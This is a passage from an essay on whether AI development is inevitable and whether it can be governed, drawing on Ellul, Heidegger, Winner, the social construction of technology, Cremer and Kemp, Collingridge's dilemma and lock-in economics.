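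Keller also takes the water image literally and observes that not all water is at the bottom of the ocean. Some is in lakes and glaciers high above the sea, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. Keller's human example is the Amish, who still farm traditionally. This example is weaker than it seems, because the Amish live inside a modern state that protects them, and their restraint has not slowed anyone else down. Keller accepts that in feudal times stronger neighbours would have conquered a less efficient society.

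The comparison with the end of the British Empire is better. Keller thinks that the United States, Canada, Australia and India would all have become independent eventually. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Someone who predicted in 1900 only that independence was inevitable would have been right but would have missed nearly everything that mattered to the people living through it, including whether it would be peaceful.

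Keller does not dispute that advanced automation is coming. Keller does not want the United States to stop AI progress unilaterally, and takes into account the deaths that delay would cause, for example by keeping self-driving cars off the roads. Keller recommends that liberal democracies control AI and pass wise laws about its gravest risks, which is very close to the combined view. If governments neglect people whose labour they don't need, citizens have to win these laws before automation makes their labour unnecessary.

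### Whether small causes can change the course

Another objection is that history is too sensitive to accidents to have a fixed course. *Human agency at stake*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies to a colleague who raised this objection against Mechanize. In the post's summary, the colleague claims that a few people and moments have an outsized effect, so technological histories diverge instead of converging. The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Had he reported an attack, a nuclear war might have left nobody to build or regulate AI.

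Both sides cite the history of printing. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but the technology transformed Europe first, partly because an alphabet needs far fewer pieces of type than Chinese script does. The colleague thinks this shows that the same invention can lead to very different histories. In the reply, senyakk thinks it shows convergence, because digital type now handles both scripts easily. Cornelis Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, and although nobody used one in combat for almost two centuries, navies eventually did.

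They are measuring different things. Senyakk grants that the length of a detour depends on circumstances, and the detours in these examples lasted for centuries. A delay that long is of little use to anyone who wants to prevent automation forever, but it would give plenty of time to anyone who wants to make it safe first.

The argument from small causes gives Barnett and colleagues less reason to be confident that development follows a fixed course, but it gives much less support to the claim that people can control that course. Weather is also sensitive to small causes, and nobody can steer it because nobody knows which disturbances will matter. The argument would support the governability claim only if people could recognise the decisive moments in time to act on them. Senyakk argues, without relying on this, that automation is inevitable but its distribution is not, so people should take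 ownership of the technology from the companies and investors who hold it now.

Kulveit argues more directly for control in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He accepts that humanity is not a very coordinated agent at present, but objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that this will change. He argues that a civilisation able to act intentionally could choose which possible technologies to develop. This is an important gap in the Mechanize argument, since incentives that constrain separate competitors need not constrain them if they can act together. Applying Kulveit's objection to AI would still take evidence that coordination is improving fast enough to matter.

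### Ellul on control as another technique

Ellul described much the same mechanism as Barnett and colleagues, but he hated the result. He called his subject technique and defined it as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity (quoted in P2P Foundation's *Technological Society*). It includes accounting, advertising, personnel management and police work as well as machines. Ellul thought that when one method is measurably more efficient than the others, the choice has in effect already been made, and the person choosing only records it.

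Jacques Ellul called technique self-augmenting, meaning that it grows without anybody deciding that it should. Each method makes others possible and creates problems that require still more methods. The car, for instance, led to traffic lights, driving tests, compulsory insurance and a profession of traffic engineers. The people who introduced these things only had to solve the next problem and did not need to want a society organised around cars.

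Control is a problem in Ellul's account because people use one technique to control another. A government that wants to manage a dangerous technology needs inspectors, statistics, forecasts and surveillance, and will prefer whichever of these works best. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2023), Ellul argues that techniques are so interconnected that a state which takes over one gradually takes over all the rest, whether or not it means to. He concludes that "technique causes the state to become totalitarian".

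The policing and surveillance that Bostrom and OpenAI's leaders thought might be necessary give this argument some force. But it doesn't establish that control must fail because it is a technique. Air traffic control is a technique, and it keeps aircraft apart. Ellul's argument concerns the drawbacks of control and its effects on a free society. Someone could accept all of it and still believe that governments can keep the risks of AI at an acceptable level, though they would also have to decide whether a government that did so would be acceptable.

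According to *Ellul and Technique*, a summary of his ideas, Ellul also thought the technical system lacked the feedback that an organised system normally has. It could not yet detect its own errors and correct them at the source. If so, safeguards would only ever patch problems that the system keeps producing. But the summary adds that this capacity may now be developing. The objection therefore depends on how well institutions learn from their mistakes, which can be investigated and may differ between aviation and AI.

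Ellul was less of a fatalist about human behaviour than his conclusions suggest. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) notes that people in Ellul's account want things and make decisions at every step, and that technique advances only by satisfying social needs. Ellul complains that technique has already shaped what people want by the time they decide.

### Heidegger on the wish for mastery

Heidegger thought the wish to control technology was itself the problem. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, he accepts as correct the common view that technology is a means to an end, even for a jet aircraft. But people who see technology only in this way will conclude that everything depends on handling it properly. They will want to master it, all the more urgently as it threatens to slip out of control.

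Heidegger thinks this misses what is distinctive about modern technology, a way of seeing that he calls *enframing*. People come to see everything as *standing-reserve*, a stock they can order up when they need it. An old wooden bridge joins the banks of the Rhine, but a hydroelectric plant turns the river into a supplier of water power. A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but the paper industry's demand for cellulose now directs his work. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) gives the more familiar example of taking a holiday to "recharge" in order to work harder afterwards.

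Heidegger names "regulating and securing" as the chief characteristics of the technological way of seeing. On his account, a plan to master AI would extend the problem it is meant to solve, because it would involve measuring, monitoring and securing AI, and treating the people it protects as quantities too.

Heidegger says that enframing is "never a fate that compels", and he rejects both blindly pushing on with technology and helplessly rebelling against it. Yet he also says that human activity can never directly counter the danger. He thinks reflection, perhaps with help from art, can begin to loosen its hold "here and now and in little things".

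Heidegger's account offers legislators little to turn into law, but it concerns a different danger from the one AI regulators have in mind. He fears that people may lose every way of understanding the world and themselves except the technological one, and he says explicitly that the threat does not come primarily from lethal machines. The danger he describes would remain, and could even grow, if regulators prevented every AI disaster. He challenges the importance of the claim that AI risk can be governed more than its truth, since nothing he says shows that regulators would fail to prevent those disasters.

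In an article for *Palladium* magazine, Zimmerman (2026) replies to Heidegger and Ellul. He accepts that technologies build on one another and change what people can choose. But he follows Aristotle in thinking that a craft takes its purpose from the people who practise it. He writes that if people become cogs in a machine, they can build cogs to replace themselves, or build a new machine.

The first half of Zimmerman's claim is a fair reply to anyone who thinks technology acts without people. The second half would not have persuaded Ellul, who thought that technique grew by building new machines to solve the problems of old ones. Zimmerman would need to show that people can choose the new machine's purpose without the old one shaping their choice.

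### Winner on ends that follow means

The American political theorist Langdon Winner takes up that problem in *Autonomous Technology*. In the usual picture of tool use, a person has a goal, chooses a means, uses it and judges the result against that goal. Winner thinks this is now the exception. In large technical systems, hardly anybody sees the whole process, and most people come in only at the last stage, as consumers, with no say in the goals or the design.

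He calls one result *reverse adaptation*, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. His example is speed-reading courses. People read for many reasons, and sometimes slow reading gives them time to think. But speed and comprehension are easy to measure, so the courses treat reading as taking in as much information per minute as possible.

Reverse adaptation, in which people change a goal to fit the instruments they have, could be a stronger objection to the governability claim than anything in Ellul or Heidegger. Suppose a government sets out to keep AI's risks at an acceptable level, and has good tests for some risks but none for others. Officials may gradually come to regard a model as acceptable because it has passed the tests, and their records would then show complete success. Regulators can look for this hazard, though, and nothing makes it unavoidable.

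Winner also discusses technological drift, in which many separate innovations add up to changes that nobody intended. He says people accepted these disruptions as inevitable because nobody bothered to ask whether there were other possibilities. If he is right, some changes seem determined only because nobody looked for alternatives. He therefore asks "What governs?" as well as who does (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*), to find out whether some conditions direct a technological society regardless of who holds power.

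He thinks the relationship between car and driver is no longer as simple as people expect, but not that the car drives itself or that nobody is at the wheel. He also doesn't call reverse adaptation necessary, though he finds it hard to see how it could be avoided in the long run without heroic efforts.

Winner differs from Ellul and Heidegger most clearly over what has gone wrong. He has little patience with debates about the use and misuse of technology, since a technology's design has usually settled the most interesting questions before anyone uses it. He also distrusts attempts to manage side effects, which he calls "one more layer of technique". But he complains that people have made their technologies badly, which makes sense only if they could have made them better. In his later book *The Whale and the Reactor*, he asks how people can limit modern technology to suit the kind of world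 they want to build. He would have them try to control the design instead of the finished product, but on the combined view, design is where people have the least choice.

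## The view that development itself is a matter of choice

Winner thought people could have made their technologies better. Other sociologists, historians and philosophers argue that people could have made almost any technology differently, and some add that people could have chosen not to make it at all. They reject the inevitability claim, so they think governing a dangerous technology can include not building it. Much of their evidence comes from close studies of how particular machines came to look as they do, the best known of which is about the bicycle.

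### How the bicycle got its shape

*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, by the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984), argues that the bicycle's development looks like a straight line only in hindsight. Histories often trace that line from the boneshaker, through the penny-farthing with its huge front wheel, to the low "safety" bicycle that people still ride. Around 1880, however, several very different machines were serious rivals. Some models that later looked like amusing mistakes sold commercially, while Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, an important step in the linear history, was a commercial failure.

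Pinch and Bijker's approach, the social construction of technology, starts by identifying the *relevant social groups*, each made up of people who attach the same meaning to an object. For the bicycle, these included people who hated it, some of whom threw stones at riders or pushed sticks into their wheels, and women, who were not supposed to ride the penny-farthing. In 1885 a magazine advised a young lady that cycling was not sinful in itself and might be excusable if she had no other way to reach church on a Sunday.

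The next step in this approach is to look for *interpretive flexibility*, which means that groups can disagree about what the object is and their disagreement can change its design. Athletic young men saw the penny-farthing as fast and virile. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so riders could go faster without pedalling faster only if the wheel was bigger, and makers built bigger wheels. Women and older men saw a machine that threw its rider over the handlebars when it hit a stone. To prevent this, some makers lowered the front wheel and moved the saddle back.

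*Closure* comes when the groups stop seeing a problem and one design becomes established. This can happen without anyone solving the original problem. The makers of one high bicycle, the Facile, advertised it as offering "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. The air tyre was accepted because it solved a different problem from the one it was meant to solve. Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, which sporting cyclists did not mind, while the public laughed at its looks and most engineers thought it a monstrosity. Cyclists and the public accepted it as a way to go faster after a bicycle with air tyres outpaced every rival on the racing track. Pinch and Bijker add that this outcome was not logically necessary, because people could have decided that speed was not what mattered most in a bicycle.

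The racing episode also gives determinism some support. Serious racers soon used only air tyres, because one rider's advantage forced the others to copy it. Barnett and colleagues describe the same pressure between countries. But this pressure existed only because people had set up races. The handicappers also partly offset it by giving riders of high bicycles a considerable head start, whereas no one does this for countries competing over AI.

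The bicycle might have developed differently, but that does not show that anyone controlled its development. The safety bicycle resulted from many separate disputes and purchases. The social construction method also depends on who left a record. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* explains that researchers identify relevant groups by looking for people who mention the object in the same way. Winner complained in 1993 that such studies miss people who are affected by a technology but had no say in it, and options that nobody powerful proposed.

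### Feenberg on who chooses the design

Feenberg focuses on who has the power to choose a technology's design. He accepts the finding that technical requirements leave room for several designs, so the one that wins could have been different. Klein and Kleinman call this underdetermination in *The Social Construction of Technology*. Feenberg thinks the winning design usually reflects the interests of whoever was in a position to choose it. Engineers then write those interests into specifications and standards, which he calls the *technical code*, and later generations mistake the code for technical necessity.

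*Questioning Technology* (1999) uses the American steamboat boiler as one example. Boiler explosions killed or injured more than 5,000 people between 1816, when regulation was first proposed, and 1852, when Congress imposed effective rules. Passengers kept buying tickets, and the owners took this as a sign that the boats were safe enough. Once the law required thicker boiler walls and safety valves, the accident rate fell sharply. Congress, rather than engineering alone, had settled how safe a boiler should be, and its rules then defined what counted as a proper boiler.

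Another example is the British debate over factory hours in the 1840s. Opponents of reform said that industry needed children and a long working day. Parliament restricted both over the following decades, and industry adapted. Feenberg takes this as a warning about claims that a technology leaves no choice, because the opponents' claim sounded realistic but turned out to be false.

He wants ordinary people to have much more say in design, and calls the result *democratic rationalisation*. Users, workers or patients bring in interests that the original designers ignored, and the technology still works. In the 1980s, for instance, France's telephone authority gave households small terminals called Minitels for looking up information, and users turned them into a popular way of chatting with strangers.

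These cases support the claim that people can govern a technology by changing it, but they are less reassuring about how quickly people can do so. The steamboat rules took 36 years and hundreds of explosions, each bad enough to win votes for reform but small enough for the country to survive. People who worry about AI often fear an accident that would leave no chance to try again.

### Leo Marx and Jasanoff on the idea of technology

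The historian Leo Marx thought the word "technology" was part of the problem. Schneider's *Technology as "an all-purpose agent of change"* quotes the end of Marx's 2010 essay on the subject, including the sentence "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." Marx argued that people have turned an abstract noun into an agent with almost magical powers, and that believing in this agent spares citizens difficult decisions but also makes them feel politically helpless.

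Schneider advises his students to avoid the word "technology" and name the particular system they mean. This is a good test for claims about AI. "Technology will replace office workers" becomes "companies will buy software that replaces office workers", which makes it obvious that somebody decides whether to buy it. But many claims of inevitability pass the test. Barnett and colleagues already argue in terms of companies and governments that want an advantage, and naming them does not show that they would ever choose differently.

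In *The Ethics of Invention* (2016), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology at Harvard, treats determinism as one of three mistaken ideas about technology. The second is technocracy, the belief that only experts are competent to manage it. The third is the idea of "unintended consequences", which she criticises for presenting harm as an accident that nobody could have foreseen and for which nobody is to blame.

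Together, these ideas are convenient for experts. If nobody can stop an invention, the only work left is to manage it. Experts can claim that work for themselves and call whatever goes wrong unforeseeable. The combined view can easily lead to the same result, since a plan such as Amodei's brain scan for AI models would leave most of the judgement to specialists. But it doesn't have to. Keller also expects advanced automation to come, but wants citizens to win laws about it while they still have bargaining power.

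### Cremer and Kemp on the study of existential risk

The most direct attack on determinism in writing about AI risk came from inside the field, in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that studied threats to human survival, criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines the hope that humans will become something better than human, the view that the best future contains the most well-being, and the belief that the far future matters overwhelmingly. They describe this approach as an ideal type and do not accuse every researcher of holding all three ideas. Their main examples are Bostrom's work and *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord.

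Cremer and Kemp argue that the approach often treats dangers as though they "naturally and apolitically arise from inevitable and near-autonomous technological progress". Its supporters have different reasons for this. Bostrom has his completion conjecture, some writers point to military and economic competition, and many effective altruists doubt that trying to control technology is a good use of money. Cremer and Kemp reply that the result is the same, because hardly anybody seriously considers stopping. That describes the advice fairly, but unlike a real determinist, someone who merely doubts that a ban is worth the money would change their mind if it became cheap.

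Cremer and Kemp argue that determinism also distorts how researchers analyse risk. Climate scientists and disaster researchers study the *hazard*, such as a river in flood, along with *exposure* (how many people live beside the river), *vulnerability* (how easily their houses collapse) and *response* (whether the rescue does harm of its own). The best-known books on existential risk mostly discuss a short list of hazards, including engineered pandemics, AI, nuclear war and asteroids. Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers who assume a technology will arrive anyway may see no point in reducing people's exposure to it.

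This part of the argument is not very convincing. People strengthen buildings because nobody can stop earthquakes. Someone who is sure that dangerous AI is coming has more reason than anyone to study exposure and vulnerability, and Bostrom's plan to build defences first is partly an attempt to reduce vulnerability.

Cremer and Kemp are more persuasive about causes. They complain that researchers who take this approach rarely examine what generates the risks, and give less attention to efforts to change the political and economic drivers. They name military-industrial complexes, huge technology firms and powerful states as the main creators of such hazards. A researcher who thinks of AI as something that simply arrives has little reason to ask who pays for it, or what would make them stop. The same institutions would run the surveillance that Bostrom thinks might be needed to keep everyone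 safe.

Cremer and Kemp are unsure whether this determinism is a belief or a wish. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe to include permanently failing to reach technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of control over nature. On that definition, giving up advanced technology for good would be a catastrophe. Ord ranks AI as the greatest risk of the next hundred years and acknowledges that delay could help, but he recommends research into making it safe. Cremer and Kemp also notice that researchers who won't consider stopping AI are often willing to stop dangerous experiments on viruses. They suspect that the difference comes from desire, since AI is central to the utopia these researchers hope for and the virus experiments are not. *Democratising Risk* (2024), a later version of their paper, still makes the charge cautiously, referring only to "an apparent commitment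 to technological determinism".

A less suspicious explanation is that companies expect to make enormous profits from AI, while hardly anyone makes money from creating more dangerous viruses, so a ban on those experiments would meet much less resistance. Cremer and Kemp say they have yet to see a convincing argument that bans are more feasible in biology. The difference in profits may be the start of one, and it fits with Bostrom's 2002 paper, which said bans would probably fail for technologies with large commercial potential.

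### Fine adjustment or a ban

Cremer and Kemp also ask why differential technological development should be easier than a ban. Its supporters would have to predict, years or decades ahead, which technologies that do not yet exist will be dangerous. They would then have to speed some up and slow others down worldwide, even though the technologies depend on one another. Cremer and Kemp think outright bans and moratoriums look simpler, and that nobody has fully explained why they would be less feasible or effective.

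The answer differs for the two halves of the strategy, speeding up defences and delaying dangers. Suppose a dangerous technology is due in year *T* and the defence against it in a later year *D*. The world is unprotected for *D* − *T* years. If funders bring the defence forward by *s* years and regulators delay the danger by *d* years, the gap shrinks to *D* − *T* − *s* − *d*. A single rich foundation can often contribute to *s* without anyone's permission, for example by paying for vaccine research, and this is plainly easier than increasing *d* through a worldwide ban.

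The delay *d*, by contrast, requires rival developers to hold back, and a moratorium lasting *d* years is one way to make them do so. Anyone who expects regulators to delay AI by five years through careful adjustment should therefore explain why a five-year moratorium would be harder. Like a slowdown, a moratorium would still delay AI somewhat if a few developers cheated. The objection that a single cheat can defeat a ban applies only to a permanent ban on something that must never be built even once.

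Cremer and Kemp cite the 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon and the history of the steam engine as evidence that choice is possible. They write that water mills were more reliable and efficient than steam engines in the early industrial revolution, but that factory owners preferred steam because they could put the engines in towns, where there were many desperate people to employ. If so, steam won because it gave factory owners an advantage, not simply because it was the better machine. That may conflict with the idea of a single technical sequence, but it is what a determinist about incentives would predict.

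Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to deliberate about which risks are worth taking, for instance in assemblies, and to approve policies before governments adopt them. They cite evidence that the public is often more cautious than its government. Assemblies might well make stopping AI development an option again, but they could not settle what to do about a rival country whose citizens had no such vote.

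### Deciding not to build human-level AI

The journalist Garrison Lovely makes this case about AI for a general audience in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025). He opens with Altman's 2019 remark that "Technology happens because it is possible," and answers that it happens because people make it happen. He lists technologies that people have restricted, from recombinant DNA experiments to human cloning, and argues that governments care about jobs and social stability as well as profit.

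He concedes that if humanity lasts for many thousands of years, nobody can know that it will never build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-level AI. He mainly objects to the message that AGI is imminent and resistance is futile. He thinks it matters a great deal whether AGI takes five, 20 or 100 years, and that people control the timing far more than the industry admits. This brings him close to people who accept that AI will eventually arrive. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but should delay it until 2040.

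Lovely's most interesting evidence is that enough computing power to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model released in 2019, existed more than a decade before anyone trained it, because people did not know it was worth doing. Barnett and colleagues report nearly the opposite for GPT-4, which followed within about two years of the necessary computing power becoming available. Both accounts can be right, since a feasible technology may go undeveloped for years while nobody knows what it is good for, and then everyone may pursue it once somebody has shown that it is worthwhile. If this is the pattern, GPT-2 is evidence that the timing was once open, but little evidence of how much freedom remains.

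He has a better argument that some freedom remains. Fossil fuels supply 82 per cent of the world's energy, so giving them up means replacing something everybody depends on, whereas nobody depends on AGI because it does not exist. Governments could also limit the rules to training runs costing more than $100 million, and leave existing systems and specialised medical AI alone. But hope of future profit can be as strong a motive as present need, and Amodei's "glittering prize" is in the future.

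Some supporters of this view say more precisely what people should refuse. *The choice before us*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, calls for closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence. Aguirre wants developers to build powerful tools that people control instead of general systems that act on their own. He treats AI much as Pinch and Bijker treat the bicycle, as a technology with several possible designs, of which the industry has chosen one.

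Critics sometimes mistake confidence for determinism. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says many leading proponents treat AGI as inevitable, and quotes Altman's statement that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build it. But a developer can be confident that it knows how to build AGI and still need permission to do so.

### Choosing a design and refusing a capability

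The evidence from bicycles and boilers has a serious limit. Cyclists, makers and the public influenced which bicycle people would ride, but nothing in the story suggests that they might have ended up with no bicycle at all. Congress changed the boiler and the steamboats kept running. In Bostrom's terms, these are choices between technologies that provide the same basic capability, and his conjecture allows for any number of them. (Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, adds that choices which look important in a close study may disappear over a longer period.)

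Even successful resistance to a technology often limits its use rather than its development. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Eisikovits (2024) points out that smartphones seemed a fact of life for teenagers until American school districts began to ban them. This is a good reason to doubt that every school must adopt AI. But the phones remained on sale, and a ban in one school works even if the school next door allows them. A country that gives up a military technology has to worry about whether its neighbours will do the same.

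So the social construction of technology supports the governability claim better than it refutes the inevitability claim. Someone who holds the combined view could accept the whole account of the steamboat and argue that AI will also arrive, but that laws can determine how often it causes serious accidents.

Supporters of choice can reply that most of the danger from AI may come from its design. If the worst risks come from general systems that pursue goals by themselves, and narrower tools could cure the same diseases, people need only refuse a design, as they have done before. This reply depends on the tools being a real substitute. Barnett and colleagues expect autonomous systems to outcompete those that need a human operator. A company that could sell either would have to give up some profit to sell the tool, unless a law bound it and its competitors.

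The case studies also cannot show that people never refuse a whole capability. Historians can examine the Bicyclette because Lawson built one, but a capability that people decided against may leave little more than a cancelled budget and committee minutes. A history of machines will therefore contain far fewer refusals than there were.

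## The view that control is possible early and is lost later

Technological determinism may be false of young technologies and become truer as they age. This would reconcile Pinch and Bijker's study of bicycle makers, who were working on a young technology, with the feeling that technology controls people, which is usually about an older one, such as the car. Winner took this view in 1980. He thought people have by far the most choice when they first introduce a technique, and that this flexibility "vanishes for all practical purposes once the initial commitments are made". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes this passage to explain why the early American hearings on AI matter. If Winner was right, whether people can stop or govern AI depends on when they try.

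### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know what those effects will be and be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that they seldom have both at the same time. Early on they can change the technology but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

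Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Now everybody knows about the harm, but so much else has grown up around the car that changing it means changing many other things too. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

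The history of lead also shows that ignorance of a technology's harms can last longer than necessary. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) describes what Collingridge called the Kehoe problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. His findings determined the limit for safe exposure, which was wrong. When a few experts dominate a field, or most funding goes to experts on one side, evidence of harm may arrive late for reasons that have little to do with the technology's age.

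Another of Collingridge's cases, which he called the hedging circle, concerns energy. To be safe, planners assume that demand for electricity will grow a great deal, and they build large power stations to meet it. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more, so the forecast turns out to be right. The planners worry mainly about failing to meet demand, so another large power station always looks safer than insulation or small local generators. After a few rounds the large stations look inevitable, even though planners chose to build them each time.

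### Keeping mistakes cheap to correct

Collingridge thought predicting a new technology's effects was hopeless, so he focused on preserving the power to change the technology. He wanted decisions to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that the mistake does little damage and costs little to correct. He called the cost of applying the remedy the control cost. When the control cost is unknown, he recommended options with low fixed costs, because there is less to write off. He also recommended keeping several technologies available and preferring many small units to a few enormous ones.

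Collingridge looked for four signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to tower blocks, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Large units are often cheaper to run once they are working, and he accepted that flexibility is usually expensive.

Croy mainly objects that people cannot decide how much flexibility to seek without some ability to predict. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because nobody had foreseen the pollution. If people knew nothing about a technology's future, he argues, they would have no reason to prefer the flexible option and might as well choose at random. But he thinks they usually know something. The effects of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been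 in 1908. He therefore recommends making sure that some of the alternatives under development are corrigible, without requiring all of them to be.

Croy is right that the dilemma exaggerates early ignorance, but he is a little hard on the remedy. Even without knowing what will go wrong with either, people can tell that a nuclear power station would be harder to undo than a programme of loft insulation. His objection does succeed on cost, because knowing this doesn't tell them how much extra to pay for the insulation.

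### How large systems gain momentum

The American historian Thomas Hughes reached a similar view by studying electricity. In the early twentieth century, London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies. Hughes (1991) writes in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* that a Londoner might make toast, light an office, walk home under street lamps and read in the evening, each with a different kind of electricity. Chicago had a single system with a few large stations, and its electricity was cheap.

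British engineers and physics were as good as anybody's. The difference came from Parliament, which from 1882 passed a series of laws that kept electricity supply within parish and county boundaries so that local governments could regulate the companies or buy them. The engineers complained that these boundaries were mostly medieval and ecclesiastical in origin and had nothing to do with the economics of electricity.

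This is good evidence that a government can control a young technology, and do so for decades. The results were less encouraging, since Londoners paid more for electricity and used less of it than people in comparable American and German cities. The rules were also hard to change, and Parliament did not create a board to build a national grid until 1926. Early laws on AI can likewise become entrenched, which is what people who call for them usually worry will happen to the technology.

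Hughes used the term *technological momentum* for the tendency of a large system to keep going in the same direction. As the system grows, it acquires equipment, trained staff, investors and habits that suit its present course. *Momentum*, an essay on Feenberg's website, says that once people have carried out the basic decisions, such a system tends to continue the same way indefinitely. Hughes did not think this made technology uncontrollable. In a mid-1980s interview with American Heritage, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he pointed out that Europeans drove small cars partly because their governments taxed engine power. Americans had no such tax, and when energy became scarce they were still driving cars designed for the cheap fuel of the 1930s.

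Another of Hughes's cases is Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River in Alabama. In 1917 the American government chose it as a place to make nitrates for munitions. According to a history of the project in American Heritage, the nitrate plant was ready in January 1919, two months after the fighting stopped, and the dam that was to power it was not finished until 1925. Much of the investment then lay idle. According to a 1936 government film, transcribed by the National Archives, this was one reason President Roosevelt asked Congress to create the Tennessee Valley Authority.

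The dam outlasted its original purpose, and the money already spent on it became an argument for finding it a new one. But the new purpose, which included developing the whole valley, was a political choice and had little to do with munitions. Momentum made it likely that somebody would use the dam but did not determine what they would use it for. People who hold the combined view expect something similar of AI.

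### How a small lead becomes permanent

Genus and Stirling compare entrenchment with the "lock-in" that the economist W. Brian Arthur described in 1989. Arthur attributes lock-in to *increasing returns*, where an option becomes more attractive as more people use it, for example because makers learn to improve it or users can share parts and knowledge.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Half of the people who need one prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive one at a time in random order. At any point, *a* people already use A and *b* people already use B.

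| | Value to someone who prefers A | Value to someone who prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology A** | 10 + *a* | 6 + *a* |
| **Technology B** | 6 + *b* | 10 + *b* |

At first everybody chooses their favourite. But once A is five users ahead, it is worth a point more than B even to people who prefer B. From then on everybody chooses A. On average, one technology gets five users ahead after 25 people have chosen, and nobody can predict which.

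The example also shows why late control is expensive. Suppose a government wants to use a subsidy to get the next person who prefers B to choose it. The subsidy has to be just over 1 point when A is five ahead, but more than 100 points when A is 104 ahead.

The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose each user adds two points to the value of B but only one to A, so B would be far better if everybody used it. A still wins permanently if the first five people all prefer it, which happens one time in 32.

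So far the example explains how people get stuck with one form of a technology, such as one kind of engine, but not how they get stuck with a whole capability, because everybody has to choose A or B. If people can also choose neither, and that is always worth 12 points, nobody adopts either technology at first. But if enthusiasts or a government subsidy provide the first three users of A, people who prefer A begin to join, and after seven users everybody does. People lose nothing by refusing A at the beginning, but after a hundred users even someone who never liked A gives up 94 points by refusing it.

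Returns don't grow forever in real life, and people do abandon dominant technologies, such as the fax machine. Still, the example shows how people could start out free to refuse a technology and then lose that freedom without anyone deciding to give it up.

### When it becomes too late

On this view, the claim that nobody can stop AI could have been false in 2015 and become true since. Amodei traced the inevitability of AI back to the transistor, and perhaps to fire. Someone who believes in momentum would date it much later, after investors, customers and suppliers had committed themselves. They could agree with Amodei that it is too late to stop AI now without accepting that it always was, but they would have to say what changed and when.

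Governance can come too late in the same way. Let *K* be the year when the evidence becomes strong enough for lawmakers to act, *L* the number of years they take to pass and enforce a law, and *E* the last year in which people would still accept the burden the law imposes. The law takes effect in time only if *K* + *L* is no later than *E*.

Different measures have different values of *E*. A halt sacrifices nearly everything that depends on a technology, so it probably becomes impractical early. A safety rule that leaves the technology in use can come much later. Congress regulated steamboat boilers when the steamboat business was well established, and the boats kept running. A technology may therefore remain governable for some time, perhaps a long time, after it can no longer be stopped.

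The combined view would be true during that period, but the period could end, so the view could be true in 2026 and false by 2036. Safety measures that require a different design also become more expensive as people build around the existing one.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Collingridge did not think his dilemma was insurmountable. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds that the dilemma arises from human decisions and institutions, so better institutions could make it less severe. Two schools of thought have tried to design such institutions.

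One is anticipatory governance, which David Guston, its best-known advocate, defines as a society's capacity to manage new knowledge-based technologies while managing them is still possible (*The Sentience Readiness Index*, 2026). A government might, for example, train inspectors before it needs them or draft a law that takes effect only if a particular danger appears. Such preparations shorten *L*, and watching for early signs of harm brings *K* forward.

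The other is responsible innovation, which the European Union has built into its research funding. Its supporters want researchers and funders to explore what might happen without claiming to predict it, listen to the public, question their own purposes, and change the direction or pace of their work in response. Genus and Stirling sympathise with these aims but think the approach pays too little attention to power. Organisers invite the public to take part while others make the important commitments elsewhere, and the discussion is often about how to carry out a plan already chosen. For example, an AI company could consult thousands of people about how to release a model without asking them whether to train it.

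*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests escaping the dilemma by keeping regulation flexible or by studying possible futures as early as possible. People have done some of this early study for self-driving cars. When fully autonomous cars were still confined to a few cities, people were already debating how such a car should choose between victims in an unavoidable crash. But starting early does not guarantee that people will pick the most important problem, and crashes that offer such a clear choice may turn out to be rare.

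Acting early can also produce bad law. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) says that some early attempts to regulate cyber activities went too far, and London's electricity laws are an older example. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes the danger of acting too late. If many firms use the same automated share-trading tool and it has a flaw, the damage could spread before regulators understand it, and regulators who wait for better information may find that their measures no longer work.

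Which mistake is worse depends on how easily people can undo each one. Parliament could repeal its electricity laws, even if it took decades, but nobody can reverse a catastrophe. Collingridge's own principle therefore supports early rules when the possible harm is irreversible, provided the rules are easy to change.

### How entrenched AI already is

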